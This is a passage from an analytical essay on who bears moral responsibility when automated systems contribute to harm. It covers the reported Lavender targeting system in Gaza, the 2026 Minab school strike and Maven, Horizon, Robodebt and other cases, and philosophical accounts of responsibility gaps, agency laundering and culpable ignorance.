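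Software may help to establish facts, such as whether a building is a school. Deciding whether 15 civilian deaths would be excessive takes moral judgment, because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Deciding what is "feasible" also takes judgment, because another hour of checking may protect a family or let an enemy commander escape.

The law judges commanders on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. A false database entry can therefore excuse a commander who had no means of discovering the mistake, but not one who could have discovered it and didn't check.

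### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, is the best-known account of such software. In this investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers anonymously described Lavender, a system the army used in the first weeks of the Gaza war, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. They said it scored most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

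About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could catch an error only if the target was a woman. Lavender sometimes marked policemen, militants' relatives and men with the same name as a fighter, and the check could not detect those mistakes.

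If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, compared with 37,000 hours at an hour per name.

According to Nordot, the officers also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior member of Hamas, and as many as 100 in an attack on a commander. The Conversation reports that another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a man marked as a target came home, often to his family.

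| Reported practice | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Bombing junior fighters in their homes | Policy |
| The score at which someone counted as a fighter | Policy |
| Adopting the list without examining the evidence | Policy, which delegated the judgment |
| Accepting 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter | Policy |
| Relying on a program's estimate of how many people were in a house | Deference |
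| Approving a name after about 20 seconds | Deference, which the policy allowed |

The policies could cause far more deaths than the misidentifications. In 100 attacks on supposed junior fighters, a 10 per cent error rate would mean targeting 10 wrong people, while the limit on bystander deaths would have allowed at least 1,500 civilians to be killed. The actual toll could have been lower, but an error-free Lavender would not have reduced the number allowed. People set that limit, and they could have set the same one for a target list compiled by hand.

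The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement that *The Guardian* published in April 2024, it said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm every time. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

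The two accounts conflict directly about what the system was for, but less so about the checks, because analysts may have had written orders to examine every target and still have spent 20 seconds on each. Records of review times could help settle this, but no outside investigator has published any. The case therefore rests on anonymous witnesses, though several of them described the same practices and had taken part in them.

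### Malice in a war

War complicates the third condition because soldiers intend to harm people, and the law allows them to harm enemy fighters. An officer who approves an attack on a policeman he mistakes for a fighter means to kill that man, but doesn't mean to kill a civilian. In these cases, malice has to mean targeting people the attacker believes are civilians, or using civilian deaths as a means to an end, such as frightening the survivors.

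By this standard, the officers needed only to be reckless to cause the policeman's death, since they knew that about one name in ten was wrong. Whoever approved a strike expecting it to kill 15 bystanders acted with knowledge, because they foresaw those deaths even if they did not want them.

Whether Israel acted without malice in Gaza is heavily disputed. In September 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide there, which requires intent to destroy a group. Israel rejects the finding. If the commission is right, Lavender was used in a malicious campaign and is a poor example of injustice without malice, even though misidentifying an individual required no such intent.

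One officer Abraham interviewed said he preferred the software because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software may well restrain a vengeful soldier if its criteria are strict. But the officer also said that the machine's coldness made the work easier, and officers may question a name only if they find killing hard.

### The school in Minab

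On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International (2026) reports that girls and boys studied there on separate floors. The strike happened at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

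Early reports put the death toll from the Iran school strike at 175 or more. Iranian officials cited in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gave a lower figure of more than 150, including around 120 schoolchildren. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that at least 123 children died and that no American targeting error this century has killed more.

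President Trump at first blamed Iran. But weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, and a preliminary American military investigation found that US forces were responsible. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

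An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school stood inside the same outer walls as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. Satellite images showed that by 2017 walls divided the two and they had separate entrances, and by 2018 the images also showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

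In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, which draws on reporting about the unpublished Pentagon investigation, explains that the analyst's system was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Others reviewed the building in later years but did not update that database either. When the war began, the database's entry for the site was at least eight years out of date.

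The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a UN panel, reported in September 2026 that the attack was indiscriminate and that there were reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime. According to the mission, the United States did not adequately verify intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose.

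### What the software did

Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines many sources of intelligence. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that Maven uses AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, to help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions.

In an Italian blog post, *Quando decide un sistema, chi risponde?*, Amalfi (2026) states that Maven supplied the school's coordinates and generated 13,000 targets in five weeks. Nobody has established the first claim. In the second, Amalfi misreads a count of the targets American forces had struck by 6 April, which doesn't show how many of them Maven proposed.

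Claude's involvement in the strike is also unproven. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Sparks Outrage After Smiling Through Question on Schoolgirls Killed* notes that no public evidence shows Claude selected the target. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation.

The strongest evidence against the way the military used Maven comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the officials said some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in that intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

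If the officials are right, the staff relied on the absence of a warning. The students in Skitka's simulated flight task made a similar mistake when they overlooked events that their computer aid had missed. People can make this mistake even when a program works as its makers intended, if they think it does more than it does. After the strike, Palantir added the kind of check that staff had imagined Maven already had. The new functions recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them said they had already found some anomalies.

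Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company did not know how the military had used its models. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said it had not violated the company's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

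Amodei's defence resembles UnitedHealth's statement that its doctors decide. A person probably did approve the strike, but a company that doesn't know how the military used its model can't know whether that person examined the target or just accepted it.

### Whether the strike needed the software

It is uncertain whether this case meets the second condition. The false information was in the target database, and officers working without Maven could have taken the same coordinates from it. The UN mission's account also weakens the argument that speed was to blame. If planners believed a senior commander was in the building, it would have ranked high even on a short list of targets.

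Maven may still have made it less likely that anyone would catch the error. Staff used to spend hours preparing proposed targets, and people familiar with the Pentagon's review said Maven had helped to cut much of this work to minutes. Central Command could have used the time saved to check each target more carefully, but it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said this pace had left less time to finalise them. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site.

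At Minab, as with Horizon, people partly handed over a judgment that was mainly factual. Nobody left a computer to decide whether bombing a school was permissible. When people set the pace and cut the staff, they made the moral decision of how much checking to require before killing whoever was in a building.

### Time pressure and fault

Soldiers under fire may have seconds to decide, and a mistake made in those seconds can be blameless. The planners of the Minab strike had more time. Their own government had chosen the date and ordered an overwhelming first assault. The school had been there for years, so someone could have checked it in January or the year before. Even late in the planning, 125 people working one eight-hour day could have given each of 1,000 targets an extra hour of checking.

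Time pressure is therefore a better excuse for the officer who received the list that morning than for the people who decided how fast he had to work.

Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at Central Command knew the building was a school and wanted to hit it. The mission found the United States reckless, writing that it had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and that this was more than negligence. But the United States acted through many people, who may have known different things. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not choose the target, and those who chose it may never have heard of the warning. An officer who trusted the database without suspecting anything was at most negligent. A commander who knew that target files were often old, and still ordered strikes faster than his staff could check them, was reckless even if he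 had never heard of Minab.

On present evidence, the strike meets the first and third conditions. It meets the second only if the reports of over-reliance are accurate. A document showing that someone knew about the school and let the strike go ahead would change the assessment of malice or knowledge.

### Whether approval is still a judgment

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Bloomberg that targeting could become so fast that human decisions amount to little more than a "rubber stamp". Amalfi likewise describes the human as a stamp, not a judge. On this view, an officer with hundreds of recommendations to approve can't weigh whether each attack is proportionate, and his signature hides that nobody has done so. Susienka's objection about dignity would apply even if every name on the target list were correct.

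Others see ordinary intelligence failures. *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, argues that machines act because people deploy them, and that responsibility "shifts, but does not disappear". On this view, commanders who choose a fast process are responsible for its results, as they would be if they relied on a careless analyst.

The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, is good evidence for this second view. The attack killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not show the embassy's new address. An intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned colleagues, but the warning did not stop the attack. Every error in the information about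 Minab had a similar error in Belgrade, where no language model was involved.

But the embassy was the only target the CIA proposed in that war. A process that can go that wrong with one target needs more checking when it handles a thousand in a day, but Central Command seems to have done less. If Abraham's sources are right, the rubber-stamp argument is stronger for Lavender, because the army had told officers they didn't need to examine the evidence. For Minab, nobody has shown how long the approving officer spent on the decision or what was on the screen.

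The claim that commanders answer "as before" is also true only if someone makes them answer. The evidence about Minab is secret, which is a simpler obstacle than the responsibility gap some philosophers think such cases leave. Within a year of the Belgrade bombing, the CIA had dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. In October 2026, nearly eight months after Minab, the Pentagon had still not published its report. Officials said the investigation was continuing, while people familiar with the plans said the report would stay unpublished at least until after the November elections. The House and Senate have both drafted measures to force its release.

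## What the cases share and who is responsible

This table compares systems that governments, companies and armies have used. The entries on the American insurers and Workday rest on unproven allegations, and the Israeli army disputes the account of Lavender.

| System | What people handed over | Who could override it | Who knew of errors | Deception | Who has answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
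| Horizon | Whether money was missing | Post Office, prosecutors, courts | Some Fujitsu and Post Office staff | Post Office kept up a fiction of accuracy; findings on individuals to come | Nobody charged yet; government pays compensation |
| Robodebt | Whether people who did not reply owed money | The department; tribunals, one debt at a time | Officials at Social Services, from 2014 | Two officials misled colleagues or the Ombudsman | Two findings of corrupt conduct, no prosecutions; government pays |
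| Dutch risk model | Whom to check | Officials who checked the claims | Benefits office, after the deputy ombudsman's 2013 warning | False answers to the privacy regulator | Cabinet resigned; government pays |
| Home care algorithm | Each person's budget and priority | No assessor | Government, by June 2026, for one disease | None reported | Ombudsman criticised the department |
| Job seekers' cancellations | Whether a penalty was appropriate | Officials in law, nobody in practice | Employment department, from 2023 | None reported | Ombudsman criticised the department |
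| PxDx and nH Predict | Whether to pay for care | Company doctors | Unproven | Alleged: plans promised that doctors would decide | Lawsuits continue |
| Workday | Which applicants to recommend | Employers | Unproven | None reported | Lawsuit continues |
| Bail scores | A forecast, as advice | Judges, who often did | Researchers, who published error rates | None reported | Judges remain answerable for each decision |
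| Lavender | Who counted as a fighter | Officers | Officers, who knew the error rate | Accounts conflict | No public finding against anyone |
| Maven at Minab | Reportedly, spotting old intelligence | Commanders | An analyst, in 2019 | None reported | Pentagon report unpublished |

In most of the civilian cases, including those of the postmasters, people with Robodebt debts and Dutch parents, the people affected had to find evidence that the computer was wrong. In both welfare scandals, people could lose money because they had not replied. The organisations had staff and records, so they were better placed to look for mistakes. Leaving the search to claimants also made mistakes look rare, because an organisation could take silence for agreement. People on a target list had no chance to object.

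In seven of the ten rows, somebody knew of the fault while there was still time to prevent some of the harm. At Minab, the analyst's note never reached the database that planners used, so a better connection between two computers might have saved the school. In Robodebt, a minister read that the law needed changing, and in the Netherlands, the Council of State warned legislators about leaving out a hardship clause. Those warnings reached people with the power to act, so better communication would not have helped.

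These failures do not depend on lies or a drive to save time or money. Robodebt's designers wanted savings and Central Command used Maven to work faster, but the Australian government says it wanted consistency from the home care algorithm, and the Post Office wanted branch accounts. Officials in both welfare scandals gave a watchdog false answers in 2017, which helped prolong an injustice that had begun years before, but no investigator has reported any deception in the home care or job seekers' cases.

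These features recur among failures, but that does not prove that they cause failure. Journalists and judges investigate systems that go wrong, while a tax office that makes people disprove its calculations may run for decades without a scandal. In contrast, judges often override bail scores, and researchers have found that the scores have only modest effects. Showing that the power to override prevents injustice would require comparing many systems, including uneventful and successful ones.

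Governments have paid billions in compensation for Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, but no criminal court has convicted anyone for building or running those systems. Either the guilty have escaped conviction or few people were guilty, and philosophers disagree about which is more likely in such cases.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes there is nobody to blame. He relied on two widely accepted conditions for holding a person responsible. The control condition requires that the person could choose freely between alternatives and affect what happened. The knowledge condition requires that they knew the relevant facts and could foresee what their choice might lead to. His argument has five steps:

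1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they meet both conditions.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody does. The manual tells the operator what to expect, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows.
4. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer can then predict or control its particular actions.
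5. For those actions, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

Matthias's argument does not apply to Robodebt or the home care algorithm. He contrasts neural networks, which he calls black boxes, with programs whose rules people can read and correct. Robodebt's averaging rule was simple enough that a person could have worked out its results on paper.

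Lavender is a better candidate, since its scores came from a statistical system. But the officers reportedly knew its error rate, so they could foresee that some names would be wrong without knowing which ones. The fourth step is therefore true of individual errors but often false of errors as a group. In another of Matthias's examples, the designers of a program that looks for lung cancer choose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, although they cannot predict which healthy patients the program will frighten.

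Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers whom to blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it can also make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
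- The commander sent it into battle, but his orders did not determine what it chose to attack.
- The machine could be responsible only if it could be an object of punishment, and for that it would have to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

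He thought that requiring human approval for every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that it would return in another form when pilots relied on computers to identify threats. Officers reportedly relied on Lavender and Maven in this way. Even so, neither case leaves the gap in responsibility he feared, because people decided how much checking to require.

A commander who releases a weapon he cannot control has also made a choice, and others can blame him for it. Sparrow could reply that taking a risk is a lesser wrong than ordering a massacre, so nobody bears some of the blame that the massacre seems to warrant. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that strong intuitions require. By this definition, a gap can exist even when several people are at fault. Robodebt may be an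 example, since the carelessness of a few offices seems small compared with unlawful demands on some 433,000 people. But these intuitions may be unreliable. People blame a driver who glances at his phone and kills a cyclist far more than one who glances and hits nobody, although both were equally careless.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could fill the gap by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check". *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether anyone can take on responsibility just by declaring it. A declaration can create duties. A minister who accepted responsibility in advance for the home care algorithm could owe an explanation and proper funding to everyone it under-assessed. But her declaration could not make her guilty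 of errors she had no way to prevent, just as a burglar's friend cannot take over his guilt by offering to go to prison for him.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people each play a small part in a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software contained errors, the manufacturer tested it too little and exaggerated its reliability, the interface was poor, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. The engineers who later analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person, because each failure might have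 been harmless without the others.

The job seekers' cancellations are the clearest example in the table, because the policy staff and the lawyers each relied on the other. The Dutch scandal involved just as many people, but a minister or the Council of State could have prevented much of the harm alone, so a large number of participants does not mean that each had little power.

It can also be hard to discover who did what, but that is a problem of evidence. The Robodebt royal commission could demand documents, and it established in detail who had written and read the early warnings. But its report came late, eight years after the scheme began.

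Some philosophers worry that blame may be spread too thinly even when the facts are known. Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, writes that it may be difficult to assign anyone more than a small percentage. This treats blame as a fixed total, so that each person's share shrinks as more people are involved. But if two officers both know that a building is a school and both sign the order to bomb it, the second signature does not halve either one's guilt. A junior programmer who wrote one harmless line of code deserves little blame because she knew and controlled little, not because she had many colleagues.

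An organisation can address the problem of many hands before anything goes wrong. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) describe a "responsibility vacuum" that can arise when managers introduce decision software. Staff remain answerable for decisions although they had no say in whether to use the program and may only partly understand it. The researchers worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, to develop guidelines and a digital tool for recording who is responsible for each stage. Such a record might have exposed the misunderstanding over the job seekers' law, since someone would have had to write down who was checking the software against the new wording. It would have helped less in Robodebt, where people knew whose job it was to ask for legal advice.

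### The decision to delegate

Other philosophers, including Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. One reason is that somebody always decides to use the machine. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that people easily overlook such decisions because the word "autonomous" has two meanings. Engineers call a program autonomous if it runs without instructions at every step, while many moral philosophers use the word for beings that can reflect on principles and choose to live by them. When managers blame a program's autonomous behaviour for deleting a company's database, they make it sound as though the program had a will of its own and obscure the fact that people gave it permission to delete files.

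The argument against responsibility gaps is that those who delegate a decision are responsible whether or not they test the system properly. If they don't, they are negligent, and if they do, they learn of the risks and choose to take them. Officials in the home care case did both, since they skipped the test before the launch and knowingly took a risk afterwards. Lavender is an example of knowingly taking a risk, if the army measured the error rate and then relaxed the checks.

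However, the dilemma leaves out people who test carefully, find no serious risk and still see the system fail. Suppose the Australian health department had tested its final rules on thousands of patients, published the rules and kept the override, but the algorithm had still misjudged people with a disease so rare that nobody in the trial had it. No one would deserve blame. Societies already accept some accidents as nobody's fault. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long delay in radio signals. Nobody blames the technician, and the public bears the cost. The department would still owe its patients the right amount of care, whether or not anyone was at fault.

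So blameless failures are possible, but none of the cases in the table is a clear example. In most of them, somebody ignored a warning or skipped a test.

### Hiding behind a system or an operator

A person who is responsible may use a system to avoid having to answer for a decision. Rubel and colleagues illustrate this agency laundering with the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without a quarrel. He appoints a committee that he knows will vote for abolition, then tells the angry teachers that the committee decided. Someone launders their agency if five conditions hold:

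1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They ensure that a person, process or machine helps to cause what happens there.
3. They present it as having some morally important quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for something that is their responsibility.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department appoints the same committee because he believes in democratic government, he has to explain only the appointment.

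Rubel and colleagues find laundering in Houston, where the school district dismissed teachers based on software that measured their pupils' progress in tests. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of that progress. But most studies find that teachers have only a small effect on the test scores such software uses, so the district gave the dismissed teachers a false account of why they lost their jobs. Rubel and colleagues do not find laundering in Eric Loomis's case, because the Wisconsin court required judges to give independent reasons for a sentence.

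UnitedHealth says that its doctors decide, which may be the reverse of what Houston did. Rubel and colleagues note that involving a person in the process can obscure who is responsible, just as using a machine can. If managers told staff to stay within 1 per cent of the algorithm's prediction, "our doctors decide" would conceal the managers' part in the decision. If the doctors were free to disagree with the algorithm and often did, the statement would be a proper answer to the question of who is responsible.

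Robodebt is an imperfect example of agency laundering. Officials deceived people about the scheme, but mostly by leaving out documents and making misleading statements, methods that don't depend on automation. The home care department openly says that its algorithm sets the budget, but for nearly a year it did not adequately explain how. That may count as laundering even if nobody meant to hide anything, though Rubel and colleagues leave open whether people can launder their agency by accident. They also warn that a manufacturer can launder its agency by claiming that there is a responsibility gap, because the claim implies that nobody has to explain why the company sold an unpredictable product.

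Agency laundering protects the person in charge, but blame may fall on someone with much less power. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had chosen what the light would show.

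The postmasters are an extreme example. They used Horizon every day but could not inspect it, and the Post Office prosecuted them for the software's errors. The home care assessor is in a milder version of the same position, because she faces a family's anger over a budget she cannot change. If the allegations are true, the Cigna doctors are different. A doctor who could have opened the file had real control over the decision, so it would be fair to blame him for not opening it, although the company would share the blame if it set an impossible pace.

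### Duties that do not depend on guilt

In *Responsibility for Justice*, Young distinguishes a liability model, which assigns responsibility to the person whose act caused a harm, from a forward-looking social connection model. Under the second model, everyone whose ordinary actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. How much each person should do depends on their power over the structure, the privileges they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others.

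In hiring, this would apply if many employers bought the same program and it shut the same capable people out of all of them. A small firm that bought it in good faith would not be guilty of the whole pattern. But the vendor and its largest customers would have the power to test and change the program, and employers could press for this through their trade associations. Rejected applicants would share the responsibility too, since they have the greatest interest in reform. Young means that they should join the effort, not that they are at fault. In the Dutch scandal, her view explains why the new government owed parents reform of the law as well as money, whether or not its ministers had supported the old law.

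The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that this lets people off too lightly. She argued that someone who has a responsibility to change an unjust practice, and year after year does nothing, eventually becomes guilty of that inaction. Her objection is convincing, and Robodebt illustrates it. Officials who inherited the scheme in 2017 had not designed it, but they became more at fault with each month they ignored the complaints.

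Goetze, drawing partly on Young, places the duty on a smaller group. He compares the makers and users of a program to parents whose child breaks a window. The parents should apologise, explain and put things right even though they did not break it, because the child's conduct is closely connected to who they are. He argues that software developers should likewise answer for their programs as part of their professional identity. Palantir did some of this when it added new checks to Maven after Minab, although it denied responsibility for the old data. The Post Office chair's apology is another example, though for most postmasters it came decades late. Goetze's view gives victims somebody to turn to without a long search for a culprit, but an organisation may also apologise to discourage that search.

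### Gaps that might be welcome

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes be glad if nobody has to bear responsibility. Some decisions are tragic, in the sense that every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever she does, and may regret it for the rest of her life. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, getting someone else to make it, or accepting the burden. Self-deception is dishonest, a human substitute suffers in the doctor's place, and accepting the burden can be crushing. Danaher thinks machines can reduce the suffering that delegation causes, because they don't suffer themselves.

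Australia's waiting list for home care involves some tragic choices, because moving one frail person up moves another down. An algorithm spares assessors from making those choices day after day. But the complaints that led to the inquiry were mostly about mistakes, such as missing how fast a patient was declining, and assessors need the power to correct the mistakes they notice. Robodebt involved no tragic choice, since payslips would have shown who owed what. Danaher's argument therefore supports delegation only where the facts are settled and a real moral conflict remains. Even there, regret can be useful, because a minister who had to read the files of people who died waiting might ask for a bigger budget.

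### What a claims officer never thought to check

In most of these accounts, people can be at fault for what they failed to notice. Oimann and Tollon observe in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate about machines repeats older disputes about responsibility, including whether such failures are blameworthy.

Suppose a claims officer at an insurance company approves a computer's recommendation to stop a woman's disability payments, leaving her with no income for three months. The program has confused her with another woman of the same name who has gone back to work. The two dates of birth in the file are different, but the officer doesn't compare them because it has never occurred to him that the program could mix people up, so his level of fault is negligence.

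Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), and Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), would doubt that he is to blame. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The officer acted from ignorance, so he is to blame for stopping the payments only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. He is to blame for his ignorance only if it resulted from some earlier failure for which he is to blame, such as missing a training course.
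3. If he did not realise that the earlier failure was wrong, he is to blame for it only if he is to blame for that ignorance too.
4. This can end only at a point where he did something that he knew to be wrong.

If the officer skipped a course on false matches, knowing that he ought to go, the blame can be traced to that choice. If the company never offered one and he has always done what his managers asked, he may never have knowingly done wrong, in which case he is blameless. Zimmerman concludes that people deserve blame much less often than we suppose. Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident in blaming people, because we can rarely be sure that they knowingly did wrong in the past.

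George Sher rejects the search for a knowing fault in *Who Knew?* (2009). He describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she deals with a crisis at her children's school, and forgets the dog is there. She never decides to neglect it, yet most people think she is responsible. Sher argues that people can be responsible for a wrong they did not notice if they had evidence of it, if missing that evidence fell below a standard that applied to them, and if their own attitudes and traits made them miss it. The officer had the two dates in front of him, and checking a claimant's identity is part of his job, so whether he is to blame depends on why he missed them. The failure is his own if he is careless, but the company may be more at fault if he had 400 files to approve that day.

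Angela Smith offers a different reason in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005). She begins with forgetting a close friend's birthday, which can be a fault although nobody chooses to forget. What we notice often reflects what we think is important. Suppose the officer always checks identities when the computer recommends paying a claim, but never when it recommends stopping one. The pattern shows that he cares more about the company's money than about the claimants, even though he never decided to, and the woman can fairly ask him to justify it. Smith's account works less well for an officer who usually checks both kinds of case and missed this one because he was exhausted.

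The sceptics' view has the unattractive result that an officer who briefly wonders whether the match is right, and signs anyway, is to blame, while one who cares too little about claimants to wonder is innocent. A sceptic can reply that the indifferent officer is a worse person but not guilty of this wrong, and that his employer may still retrain or dismiss him. But the woman's complaint is that he did not bother about her, so it is odd to treat his indifference as an excuse. Sher and Smith have the stronger argument when the failure reflects what a person cares about. The sceptics are still right to urge caution about punishment, because it is hard to tell from outside whether an official was indifferent or only overworked.

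For Robodebt, this dispute matters only for blaming the scheme's early designers, some of whom may never have asked how averaging worked. The sceptics could still blame any official who read the complaints of 2017, understood them and carried on, because that official would have done wrong knowingly. The dispute matters more for the health program that used spending as a measure of need, whose designers may never have doubted that measure, and for an officer who trusted the database entry for the school in Minab.

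What counts as careless also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released one of the early computer worms, a program that copies itself, and did not expect it to spread so fast. Few people had seen such a thing then, so it is unclear whether he was negligent, but nobody could use that excuse today. The home care algorithm's designers could not claim inexperience either, because the Robodebt report had appeared more than two years before the launch.

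### What computers add to bureaucracy

Officials caused injustice without malice long before they had computers, and Arendt's phrase "rule by nobody" described paper-based bureaucracies. Software might make such injustice worse through its scale, speed, opacity or apparent neutrality.

Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail bias", which affects the cases that one prejudiced official handles, from "wholesale bias", which affects everyone subject to the same system. Robodebt shows the effect of scale most clearly, but a law or company policy can also cause wholesale bias. The Dutch repayment rule ruined families across the country, and Duke Power's diploma requirement applied to every applicant for the better jobs. Computers reduce the work of applying a rule. Dutch officials could check only as many claims as they had staff for, whereas Robodebt removed that limit.

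Speed mattered in the targeting cases and, if the allegations are true, at Cigna. Adensamer and colleagues note that employers expect staff to decide more quickly once they have software, while still holding them responsible for the results. But speed had little to do with Horizon, whose victims went through months of investigation and full criminal trials, and it doesn't explain the home care decisions, which follow a long interview and often a longer wait. A fast system is most dangerous when the harm comes before anyone can object, as in an air strike, whereas there is time to correct a false debt if someone is willing to do so.

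In the Robodebt, Horizon and home care cases, the secrecy came mostly from people and contracts rather than mathematics. Robodebt's method was easy to understand, and outsiders spotted the error soon after the letters went out, but officials kept the legal advice to themselves. Horizon's bugs were harder to find, but the main obstacle was that Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records. The home care algorithm applies written rules, yet the Ombudsman still called it a black box. Mathematics may be a bigger obstacle with Workday's tools, although a court ruling also keeps the company's own tests from the plaintiffs. Software can even make an office easier to inspect, as the bail scores did.

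Apparent neutrality did the most harm in the Horizon trials. If an auditor had accused a postmaster of theft from memory, the defence could have questioned the auditor's eyesight, arithmetic and motives. But the accusation came from a computer, and there was a legal presumption that the computer was working properly. A similar trust contributed to the deaths of 290 people in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two nearby warships had identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the cruiser's advanced Aegis system had given its crew better information.

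People do not always trust machines so readily. Judges regularly ignored the bail scores, and in the experiments on moral advice, participants followed advice from a human about as often as advice from ChatGPT. How much people trust a machine may depend on what other information they have. A bail judge has the case file and years of experience with similar defendants, while a jury in a Horizon trial often had little besides the computer's figure and the defendant's word.
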